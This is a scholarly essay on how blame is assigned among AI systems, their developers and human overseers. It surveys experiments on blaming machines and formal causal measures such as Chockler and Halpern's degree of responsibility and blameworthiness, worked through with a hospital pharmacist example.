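
An average blame rating for a machine may hide a split between people who blame machines and people who think blaming them is a mistake. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found this kind of split. In its three studies, 1,153 participants considered cases in which an AI system rejected a job applicant or gave an emergency patient low priority. They rated how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved on a scale from 0 to 6. The user was the company or hospital, not a person checking the system's decisions.

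Lima and colleagues studied whether an AI that explains its decisions makes it easier to hold people responsible. A simple explanation did not change how much participants blamed anyone. When the explanation was discriminatory, for instance because it cited the patient being a woman, participants blamed the developer more and the user slightly more, but hardly changed their view of the AI. When the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital.

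Blame for the AI itself depended mainly on participants' attitudes to blaming machines, which the researchers identified by sorting their written reasons. Participants who pointed to the machine's own role blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, and those who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it about 1.4 points less. Those who said the system only followed its programming blamed it about 1 point less. The statistical model explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI when it included these attitudes and 3% when it didn't.

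The 44% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was predicting participants' ratings from their own explanations of those ratings. Someone who gives software a zero will naturally write that software can't be blamed. The researchers tried to change people's views by telling some of them that the AI had learned its own rules, but this barely changed how autonomous participants thought it was. The study shows that people disagree about blaming machines, but it doesn't show what causes the disagreement.

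The same disagreement may appear in the loan studies. When Nyilasy and colleagues' observers judged a serious mistake, their answers were about twice as spread out for a human-AI pair as for two humans. Some observers may have split the responsibility evenly while others gave nearly all of it to the person.

Lima and colleagues found that participants who pointed to the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did, and blamed the user about as much. This counts against the worry that companies can use an AI system to deflect blame, at least when the story names the company.

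### Overseers judging themselves

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had people oversee an AI instead of reading about it. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into a flight, a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera occurred, and a sound signaled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

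A simulated AI support system grayed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. For the first nine flights, it always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were. They also rated how much they had caused the outcome and how well they had understood the situation.

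Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was large, with the number of options accounting for about 36% of the variation in how participants ranked on this question. Those with one action also felt they had caused less and understood less. Ratings of the developer did not differ among the groups. Ratings of the AI differed only between the groups with one and six actions, and the effect was small. Participants without a choice therefore did not clearly shift the responsibility they no longer felt to the AI or the developer, which is roughly how a responsibility gap would seem to the person involved.

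Decision accuracy followed the same pattern. Over the first nine flights, participants with only one available action decided more accurately and faster than everyone else. Reducing the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement. So the support system improved decisions only when it left participants a single action, and those participants felt less responsible for the result. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require human oversight in such cases. However, their system was right every time until the last flight. With a less reliable system, an overseer with only one option would have to accept the system's errors too.

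Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not save the drone. By contrast, a pharmacist who approves or rejects a single drafted order has a real choice, because rejecting a wrong draft prevents the harm. The result would apply to her if rejecting the draft became impractical, for example if the ward needed the drug at once and she had no time to find an alternative.

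The last flight complicates the researchers' conclusion that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. No one could have prevented that crash, but participants with six actions felt more responsible for it than those with one. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. Or the appearance of a choice may have been enough. If so, a designer could make overseers feel responsible by giving them buttons that do nothing useful, a risk that Faas and colleagues raise.

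### How well the evidence fits a moral crumple zone

None of these experiments shows both that people blame an operator more than her control warrants and that they do so because she was working with a machine.

Beckers and colleagues have the best evidence that people can blame someone without regard to how much control they had, but their study had no comparison case without a machine. People might be just as hard on a driving instructor who failed to grab the wheel from a student. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that they would, since participants blamed a human monitoring another human driver as much as a human monitoring a machine. People may be harsh toward anyone whose job was to watch and who missed something.

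The loan studies and Carro and Lagnado's role swap show that people put more responsibility on a human than on an AI in the same position. But neither varied how much control the human had, so people may reasonably have blamed the human more because only the human can deserve blame.

Several results suggest that the human does not always absorb the blame. Participants put most of it on a machine that wrongly took over from a human driver and, in another scenario, on an AI that chose to commit a crime its user had not asked for. They also blamed companies and developers heavily when the scenario included them. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier work in which people held AI systems more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, and about equally responsible in healthcare. The pattern Elish describes seems most likely when the human's job was to catch the machine's mistakes, both missed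 one, and nobody mentions who designed the arrangement. Many oversight jobs, including the pharmacist's, fit this description.

Vignettes also leave out much of what happens after a real accident. Participants get all the facts at once, whereas investigators may need months to establish who did what, and the parties have reasons to dispute it. Vignettes therefore cannot reproduce the first days after an accident, when Elish expects most of the misattribution. The ratings have no consequences either. A participant who gives Robyn 80 points does not have to decide whether she should lose her license or go to prison, and might hesitate if they had to.

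The participants were mostly British and American volunteers from online panels, and few of the people Beckers and colleagues tested regularly drove a partly automated car. None of these experiments asked nurses, pharmacists or hospital managers to judge a colleague who had approved an AI's error, although they would have to make such judgments first.

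## How does a causal model put a number on responsibility?

An investigator can also estimate responsibility without asking anyone whom they blame, by writing down a causal model of the accident and computing the answer from it. Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed such a measure in *Responsibility and Blame*, and many later ones build on it. Their "degree of responsibility" is based only on how the outcome depended on the events in the model. It leaves out what the parties intended and what else they could have done, and it assumes that the investigator knows all the relevant facts. Only a companion measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what the parties knew.

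### When there are more causes than necessary

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs, as in the dry forest. Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election in which Mr. B beats Mr. G 11–0. If any one voter had switched, Mr. B would still have won, so no single vote is a but-for cause of his victory. If he had won 6–5, each of his six votes would have been a but-for cause.

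*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case of the same kind. In 2008, at the end of a five-hour siege in London, three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him by itself. He would still have died if any one of the three shots had missed, so by the but-for test, none of the shots caused his death.

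Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already developed a way around this problem. They ask whether the outcome would have depended on the event if some other things had been different, and they call those differences a contingency. If five of the other voters had chosen Mr. G, the result would have been 6–5 and the vote in question would have decided it, so that vote is a cause of the actual 11–0 win. Likewise, each marksman's shot is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the other two had not fired.

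If any contingency were allowed, far too many things would count as causes, so the definition has several conditions:

- The event and the outcome both actually happened.
- Under some contingency, changing the event changes the outcome.
- Under the same contingency, leaving the event as it was still produces the outcome. This must remain true if we put any of the variables that lie between the event and the outcome back to their actual values.
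- The cause includes nothing superfluous. If throwing a rock breaks a bottle, "throwing a rock and sneezing" is not a cause.

The degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the event. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

In the 11–0 election, k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, because six voters would have had to switch to reverse the result. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each of the winner's voters gets 1 and each of the loser's voters gets 0. If the vote were 1001–0, each voter would get 1/501.

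Each marksman gets 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold their fire for the outcome to depend on that marksman's shot. The barrister's aiming of the gun gets 1, because in Lagnado and colleagues' model nobody would have fired without it.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They use the measure to check how well a computer system tolerates faults. If a component's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1, the system has no backup for that component.

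### Suzy and Billy's rocks

The third condition on the list matters most when one cause produces the effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later.

The simplest model has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, which shatters if either person throws:

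BS = max(ST, BT).

The shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if Billy's throw is changed, so Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and Billy's is also 1/2 by the same reasoning. The model represents the actual events the same way it would represent a case in which both rocks hit at once.

A better model adds a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it (SH = ST). Billy's hits only if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits:

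BS = max(SH, BH).

Now Billy's throw is not a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, but under the third condition we must also check what happens when we reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, 0. The bottle then survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the test and his degree of responsibility is 0.

Suzy's score rises to 1 because we can hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0, which changes nothing from what really happened, and the bottle then depends on Suzy alone. But this means imagining that Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and his perfectly aimed rock misses. Chockler and Halpern suggest that an investigator may want to rule out such an unreasonable contingency. Suzy's throw is then decisive only if we suppose that Billy did not throw, so her score returns to 1/2.

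So Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1, depending on the model and the contingencies the investigator allows. Chockler and Halpern add that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible, although his score in the better model is 0.

### One pharmacist or several

In the pharmacy case, the AI's wrong draft and the pharmacist's approval are both but-for causes of the harm, so k is 0 and each gets a responsibility score of 1. The pharmacist's score would be the same whether or not the system had marked the draft as uncertain, and even if the chart gave the wrong weight and no check could have revealed the error.

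Now suppose the hospital has several pharmacists and all of them approve the wrong draft. Their scores depend on the hospital's rule for releasing an order:

| Rule | Harm equation | Wrong draft | Each approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist approves | H = min(W, A) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either of two approvals is enough | H = min(W, max(A₁, A₂)) | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Any one of n approvals is enough | H = min(W, max(A₁, …, Aₙ)) | 1 | 1/n | 2 |
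| Both pharmacists must approve | H = min(W, A₁, A₂) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When either pharmacist's approval is enough, one approval becomes decisive only if the other changes to a rejection, so each pharmacist gets 1/2. With n pharmacists, the other n − 1 would all have to reject the draft, so each gets 1/n. When both pharmacists must approve, either could have stopped the order alone, so each gets 1. The wrong draft gets 1 in every case, because a correct draft would have prevented the harm regardless of who approved it.

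Two pharmacists can therefore do the same thing and get different scores under different approval rules. Suppose they check every draft carefully and independently, and each misses 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 wrong drafts, both will miss 9. If both must approve, only those 9 do harm, and each pharmacist gets a score of 1 for each of them. If either approval is enough, 51 get through, because the hospital stops only the 49 that both pharmacists catch. The 51 include the same 9 drafts, but each pharmacist now gets 1/2 for each of those. The score is lower because neither pharmacist could have stopped those orders alone, not because the pharmacists were more careful or the rule is safer.

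Timing can matter too. If the first approval releases the order and the second comes a minute later, the pharmacists are like Suzy and Billy. In a model that records whose approval released the order, the second pharmacist gets a responsibility of 0, even though both made the same mistake.

The scores are not shares of a whole, as the last column of the table shows. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies the measure to teams of AI agents, also notes that its degrees need not add up to one. Lagnado and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's argument that several people can each be fully responsible for an outcome, since "fully" does not mean "solely". But a jury that has to divide 100% of the blame, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, could not use such scores directly.

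Courts may also reject the idea that each approver is less responsible when there are more approvers. Chockler and Halpern quote a standard principle of American injury law that a wrongdoer is no less responsible merely because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. By that principle, if two pharmacists carelessly approved the same order, neither could claim to be less responsible because the other's approval would have been enough.

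### Choices that change the score

A modeler can change a score by grouping the variables differently. Chockler and Halpern show this with the 11–0 election. If one variable represents the first voter and another represents the other ten, only one variable has to change to make the first vote decisive. The first voter's score rises from 1/6 to 1/2, although the election is the same. In a hospital where any one of ten approvals is enough, a pharmacist's score would rise from 1/10 to 1/2 if the investigator combined the other nine approvals into one variable.

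Chockler and Halpern propose to deal with this by weighting the variables. They also want the weights to distinguish between people who contribute different amounts. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch, which can hold 999 pounds, collapses. They score each person at 1/2, apparently by mistake. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so their own definition gives both people 1, with or without weights. Weights do help if either load alone would have broken the porch. Each person then scores 1/2 without weights, and weighting by pounds changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.1. Approvals have no equally obvious unit for weighting, for example when comparing a pharmacist's approval with a colleague's.

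The formula also counts every change as one, regardless of size. Changing "approve" to "reject" counts the same whether the error was obvious or almost invisible. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), which deals with software-controlled machines, addresses a related problem by adding a measure of how far each imagined change departs from what actually happened. A version for human overseers would need to measure how hard it would have been for them to act differently.

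Computing the score is easy for a pharmacy with a few variables but can be very hard for a large system, which has many more combinations of changes to consider. Chockler and Halpern proved that the problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) therefore approximates the score by sampling random events.

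### Do people judge responsibility this way?

Chockler and Halpern suggest judging their definition by how useful it is, and particularly by how well it captures people's intuitions. They do not claim that it is correct in any absolute sense. Psychologists have used team games to test how well it matches those intuitions.

In one of the first tests, which Lagnado and colleagues review, Gerstenberg and Lagnado had each participant play on a team with three imaginary teammates. Each player had a short time to count the triangles in a complicated figure. Under one rule, the team won if at least one player got the exact number. Under another, it lost if anyone was off by more than two. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

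Players got less credit for a win when more of their teammates had also succeeded, and less blame for a loss when more had also failed, as the formula predicts. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, the formula predicted the ratings better than either a simple but-for test or a model based only on how far off each player's count was. But the size of the error still mattered. When the limit was two, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three, although both had failed and the extra error didn't change the result.

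Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado used a different game to rule out the possibility that these results only show people dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among everyone who failed. Their teams had four players, A, B, C and D, and in one version the team won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. The researchers compared two losses in which three players failed. When only C succeeded, D's result was the only one that had to change before A's failure was decisive, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. When only B succeeded, three results had to change, with B failing and C and D succeeding, so A's degree is 1/4. Participants blamed A more in the first case, even though the same number of players had failed in both.

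However, when all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although the formula gives all four 1/3. Zultan and colleagues explain the difference by the number of ways each failure could have become decisive. For A there was only one, in which both C and D succeeded. For C there were two, since D could have succeeded along with either A or B. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes the same criticism on theoretical grounds, that the formula uses the smallest number of changes and ignores how many contingencies there are.

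Lagnado and colleagues' own experiment found a larger discrepancy. Forty people judged contestants in an imaginary game show. They rated how critical one player was to the team before anyone had played, then how responsible that player was for various results. They rated a player as highly critical if the team couldn't win without her, and as less critical if a teammate could succeed in her place.

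Responsibility ratings depended on both the number of changes the formula counts and how critical the player had been beforehand. When the rules of the game stayed the same, a player's average rating was 48 out of 100 if two teammates' results had to change before hers was decisive, 58 if one did, and 82 or 90 if none did. When the number of changes stayed the same, more critical players got higher ratings. In one pair of losing teams, the averages were 66 and 25. Across all the situations, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the ratings was 0.77. Adding how critical the player was raised it to 0.90.

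The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact formula than those correlations suggest. A but-for test did almost as well, with correlations of 0.74 alone and 0.89 in combination, because the test and the formula made very similar predictions for most of the situations. The better evidence for a graded measure is the rating of 48 for a player whose own success would not have saved the team, since a but-for test would assign that player no responsibility.

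In one comparison, where everyone on a team had failed, participants held a player more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The formula predicts the opposite, because a player who could have won the game alone is a but-for cause of the loss.

The hospital's two approval rules differ in the same way, if catching the error counts as success. When both pharmacists must approve, one catch is enough to protect the patient, so if both miss the error, each gets a score of 1. When either approval is enough, both have to catch the error, so if both miss it, each gets 1/2. The game results suggest that people would blame each pharmacist more when either approval is enough, because the patient's safety depended on both of them. People may feel that a second required signature makes each pharmacist less essential, much as a witness to an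 attack feels less responsible in a crowd, though the formula gives every witness a score of 1 if any one of them could have stopped the attack. But people might judge pharmacists differently from players in the game, because failing to click on a moving dot breaches no professional duty.

Participants in these games readily gave several players high ratings, so they did not seem to be dividing a fixed total. This fits the formula better than the results from Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories. In those stories, people blamed the user less when another contributor was mentioned, but under the formula a but-for cause keeps its score of 1 no matter how many other but-for causes an investigator adds.

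### Does causation come in degrees?

A degree of responsibility of 1/2 seems to imply that one thing can be less of a cause than another. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense, and some who accept degrees apply them only to how much a cause contributes.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, hold that an event either is a cause or is not, but that its contribution can be larger or smaller. To measure an event's contribution, they count the sets of actual events that were sufficient for the outcome and in which that event was necessary. Suppose a draft needs only one pharmacist's approval, and two pharmacists approve a wrong draft. Three sets are sufficient for the harm: the draft with the first approval, the draft with the second, and the draft with both. The draft is necessary in all three sets, but each approval is necessary in only one, because either approval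 is enough when both are present. The counts add up to five, so the draft's share is 3/5 and each approval's share is 1/5.

Braham and van Hees's numbers are shares that always add up to one, unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores. Braham and van Hees say that Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1) reflects the extent to which there are other causes, not an event's share in bringing about the outcome. But their own method also depends only on the structure of the case. With a single pharmacist, it would assign half the responsibility to her and half to the AI, no matter how hard the error was to see.

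Alex Kaiserman also grades contributions rather than causation. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, illustrate his view with Alice and Bob, who surround a tree together. Neither can surround it more than the other, but one can contribute more to the surrounding. They also quote Sara Bernstein, who calls an adequate theory of degrees of contribution "essential" for understanding how causation bears on moral responsibility. But Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, cite the same work by Bernstein for its survey of reasons to doubt that a theory of causation can supply the differences that moral responsibility requires.

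In *More of a Cause?* (2019), Carolina Sartorio argues that causation only appears to come in degrees. A short summary of it, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, uses the example of a dish made with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but other beans would have done just as well, whereas the cilantro is a small ingredient that nothing else could replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributes more overall, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

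Her two criteria also give different results for the pharmacy. A wrong draft and an approval are equally necessary for the harm, but a wrong draft comes much closer to being sufficient. If the pharmacist checks every draft carefully, a wrong draft has a 30% chance of harming a patient. An approval has only about a 0.3% chance, assuming she approves every correct draft, because 30 of her 9,930 approvals are of wrong ones. The AI and the pharmacist therefore contribute equally by the necessity criterion, but the AI contributes about a hundred times as much by the sufficiency criterion.

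Baron and colleagues make a similar argument using the writing of their own paper. They suppose that one author had the idea, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact might matter for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions, but none is the true degree of causation. The same goes for blame. If one company director loses a million dollars through mild carelessness and another loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence, they see no need to convert the losses or the negligence into an amount of causation before comparing them.

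Illari and colleagues reply that degrees of causation can be real and useful even if there is more than one correct way to measure them. They point out that people's graded judgments follow consistent patterns across many experiments. These judgments reflect more than uncertainty, since participants sometimes reported complete confidence that something was a weak cause. Scientists also need degrees to choose among the many causes of something like obesity. This is a good defense of using several measures for different purposes, but it is less help to a hospital that needs a single division of blame. Illari and colleagues also agree with the skeptics that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

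The hospital can use Chockler and Halpern's number without settling the dispute if it takes the number literally. A score of 1/2 means that one other approval would have had to change before the outcome depended on this pharmacist's approval. It does not mean that she deserves half as much blame as someone with a score of 1.

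## How do blame measures allow for what the overseer knew and could have done?

In the pharmacy case, the pharmacist's degree of responsibility is 1 whether or not the system marked the draft as uncertain. Chockler and Halpern define a second number, the degree of blame, to allow for what the pharmacist knew. A later measure, the degree of blameworthiness, also allows for what else she could have done and what she would have had to give up to do it.

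### The degree of blame

The degree of blame depends on the agent's epistemic state, a list of the situations she considers possible before she acts, with a probability for each. The situations can differ in their facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, or in how the world works, such as whether a drug harms people who have it. For each situation, the investigator works out what her degree of responsibility would be if it were the real one, multiplies that by the situation's probability, and adds up the results:

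degree of blame = sum of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows who has the live bullet. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank would have responsibility 1 and blame 0, while one who was wrongly certain that he had the bullet would have responsibility 0 and blame 1.

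When the pharmacist approves a draft, her degree of responsibility is 1 if the draft is wrong and 0 if it is right, because a correct draft causes no harm. Her degree of blame is therefore the probability that the draft is wrong, given what she knew. That probability is 0.01 if she knew only the overall error rate, 0.30 if the system had marked the draft, and about 0.004 if she knew how the marks work and saw that this draft had none.

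The degree of blame gives too little weight to a pharmacist's care. Suppose she checks a marked draft carefully, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Out of 200 marked drafts, a careful check catches 42, and 18 of the remaining 158 are still wrong, so her degree of blame is 18/158, or 0.11. A colleague who approves an unmarked draft without looking has a degree of blame of 0.004. The careful pharmacist gets about 28 times as much blame because she approved a riskier draft, even though she did more to make it safe.

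The degree of blame also does not account for the person's alternatives. Chockler and Halpern consider President Truman partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible would also require considering what else he could have done.

### The degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what the agent did with each of her alternatives. They first ask how much her action raised the chance of harm:

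δ = (chance of harm from what she did) − (chance of harm from the alternative).

If the alternative was at least as dangerous, δ is 0. They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost her more. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he did nothing and Tom died. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, but people do not usually blame someone like Bob. The cost can also be time, mental effort or emotional strain. The degree of blameworthiness relative to one alternative is

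δ × (N − extra cost)/N.

The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than what she did, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it determines how far cost excuses her. Bob's score is close to 0 if N is only slightly larger than the cost of his death, and close to 1 if N is a thousand times larger. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is her highest score across all the alternatives.

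Suppose that approving a draft without a careful check costs the pharmacist 0, a careful check costs 6, and rejecting the draft outright costs 9, because she then has to get a new order written. Let N be 10. The fraction (N − extra cost)/N is then 0.4 for the check and 0.1 for the rejection. If she approved without a careful check, her scores are:

| Draft | Alternative | δ | Fraction for cost | Score |
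|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Careful check | 0.01 − 0.003 = 0.007 | 0.4 | 0.0028 |
| Ordinary | Rejection | 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Marked | Careful check | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.084 |
| Marked | Rejection | 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The overseer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.0028 for an ordinary draft, about which she knows only the overall error rate, and 0.084 for a marked one. Both are lower than her degrees of blame because a careful check would have taken effort and missed some errors.

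An alternative action counts only if it would have made the harm in question less likely. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people die after someone does not pull a lever. Pulling it would not have saved five of them but would have cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. The person is not blameworthy for the five deaths and has a blame score of 0.8 for the sixth, before any reduction for cost. Similarly, if the reviewers of the Minab target had only outdated records, checking those records again would not have made the strike less likely, so they would be blameworthy only for not rejecting the target.

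### Who sets N, and how to count cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect of cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to depend on the situation. In the pharmacy, N can be any number above 9. For a marked draft, the pharmacist's score is 0.07 if N is barely above 9, 0.084 if N is 10, and 0.273 if N is 100. As N grows, the score approaches 0.30, her degree of blame. Whoever sets N after an accident can therefore change her score by a factor of more than four. A hospital that wanted to blame her would choose a high N, and her lawyer would choose a low one.

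N also affects which alternative the pharmacist is blamed for not taking. If N is above 16, rejection scores higher than the careful check, so the pharmacist is blameworthy mainly for not rejecting the draft. But 70% of marked drafts and 99% of all drafts are correct, and rejecting those would delay patients' medicine. The investigator would have to include that delay in the cost of rejection, or the formula would favor a pharmacist who rejects everything.

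N matters less when the investigator compares two decisions with the same costs. Approving a marked draft without a check is 30 times as blameworthy as approving an ordinary one, whatever N is, so the comparison is more reliable than either blame score alone.

Another problem is that if the pharmacist carefully checked a marked draft and missed the error, her score is only a quarter lower than if she had not checked at all. Her only safer alternative was to reject the draft, which would have removed a 9% chance of harm. Since she had already spent 6 on the check, rejection would have cost only 3 more, so her score is 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063, compared with 0.084 for not checking.

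In *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, Cao and Naumov (2019) call this extra cost the "relative sacrifice" and contrast it with the "absolute sacrifice", the full cost of the alternative. They imagine a man on his way to buy his ill child a 1,000-yuan wheelchair. He passes an injured girl and could instead put the 1,000 yuan toward her medical bill. Doing so would cost him nothing extra, but Cao and Naumov think the full 1,000 yuan is probably the better measure of his sacrifice. They find relative sacrifice more suitable when someone skimps on safety and a small additional expense could have prevented a tragedy.

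If we count the full cost of rejection, the careful pharmacist's score falls to 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, about a ninth of the careless pharmacist's, which seems a more sensible difference between someone who checked and someone who didn't.

Cao and Naumov's own system treats sacrifice as a limit instead of a discount. A person is blameable at a given level of sacrifice if she could have sacrificed that much or less and guaranteed that the harm would not happen. In the pharmacy, only rejection guarantees this, and it requires a sacrifice of 9. A careful check doesn't count because it sometimes fails. This is a serious drawback for judging overseers, who can often reduce a risk but seldom eliminate it.

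### Whose beliefs count

The degree of blame and the degree of blameworthiness both depend on probabilities, so the investigator has to decide whose probabilities to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if the investigator uses what he actually believed. But a lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger, which was well documented, and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if the investigator uses what he would have believed after doing so.

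Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise would not base blame on the actual beliefs of a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings he had received about a drug, or of a drunk driver who thought an accident was unlikely. They would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. If blame depended on actual beliefs, a pharmacist could avoid it by never learning how often the system is wrong.

A third option is to use the person's beliefs after the event. Once a wrong draft has harmed a patient, the pharmacist knows that her approval was a but-for cause, so her degree of blame for approving it is 1, even if the draft was unmarked and she had no reason to suspect it. Her degree of blame for not checking an ordinary draft rises from 0.007 before the event to 0.70 after it, because a careful check would have caught 70% of such errors.

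Chockler and Halpern show the same effect with the example of a farmer whose insecticide spraying raises his neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300 in discomfort and lost work, so before anyone falls ill, the expected damage from spraying is $30. If the neighbor does catch a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying caused it, so the farmer's share of the damage is $100. The figures agree on average, because a farmer who pays $100 in the 30% of cases where the neighbor falls ill pays an average of $30 per spraying. The $100 figure is appropriate for compensation, since only injured people claim it. The $30 figure is better for judging the farmer's behavior, since he could not have known whether the neighbor would fall ill.

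According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories use each of the three epistemic states. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) connects two of them to different ways of assigning responsibility for AI agents. An approach based on intention and culpability requires actual knowledge of the facts, while one based on risk and negligence depends on whether the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

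It is often unclear what an overseer should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that nobody has a complete set of probabilities, and that people would disagree about which probabilities a "reasonable" person should have. The EU's AI Act offers some guidance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly, and that the deployer must choose competent, trained staff with enough authority. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions.

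What an overseer should have known therefore depends partly on her employer. If the hospital never told its pharmacists that 30% of marked drafts are wrong, it may be unfair to judge them by that figure. Even training may not prevent over-trust. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and over-trust in the AI accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help. An investigator who assumes that a reasonable overseer always remembers the true error rate may expect more than most experts can manage.

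### When someone else would have approved it anyway

The pharmacist's beliefs about her colleagues can also lower her score. Suppose an order needs approval from only one of two pharmacists, and each is certain that the other will approve a marked draft. Rejecting the draft would then not change the chance of harm, so δ is 0 and neither pharmacist is blameworthy.

Sander Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, considers this kind of result unacceptable. (A different Beckers led the study of distracted drivers.) His example is a firing squad whose members each expect the others to shoot, so that under the measure, nobody is responsible for the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a score of 0 when the outcome was certain, but say people can seldom be certain. For example, in an election where the army would install the same winner anyway, the army might fail. They are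 right, but this uncertainty makes little difference in the pharmacy. If each pharmacist thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will reject the marked draft, δ rises only to 0.03 before the reduction for cost.

Beckers's solution is to hold someone responsible if she could have made her own act less likely to cause the harm without making the harm itself more likely. Each pharmacist could have done this by rejecting the draft. His graded version multiplies the increase in the chance of causing the harm by a weight, α, and adds the result to δ. For a marked draft, each pharmacist who was certain of the other's approval would get 0.30α. The score is no longer 0, but somebody has to choose α. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame needs no such weight. It would be 0.15 for each pharmacist, because each has a 30% chance of bearing a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

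### When the employer makes checking costly

Suppose the hospital cuts staff, and the time pressure raises the cost of a careful check from 6 to 8. The pharmacist's blameworthiness for approving a marked draft without a check falls from 0.084 to 0.042, which is reasonable because her job has become harder. But nobody else's score rises, because the calculation includes only her choices. Raising the cost of checks further cannot bring her score below 0.03, because she could still have rejected the draft. To lower it further, the hospital would also have to raise the cost of rejecting drafts, for instance by reprimanding pharmacists who cause delays.

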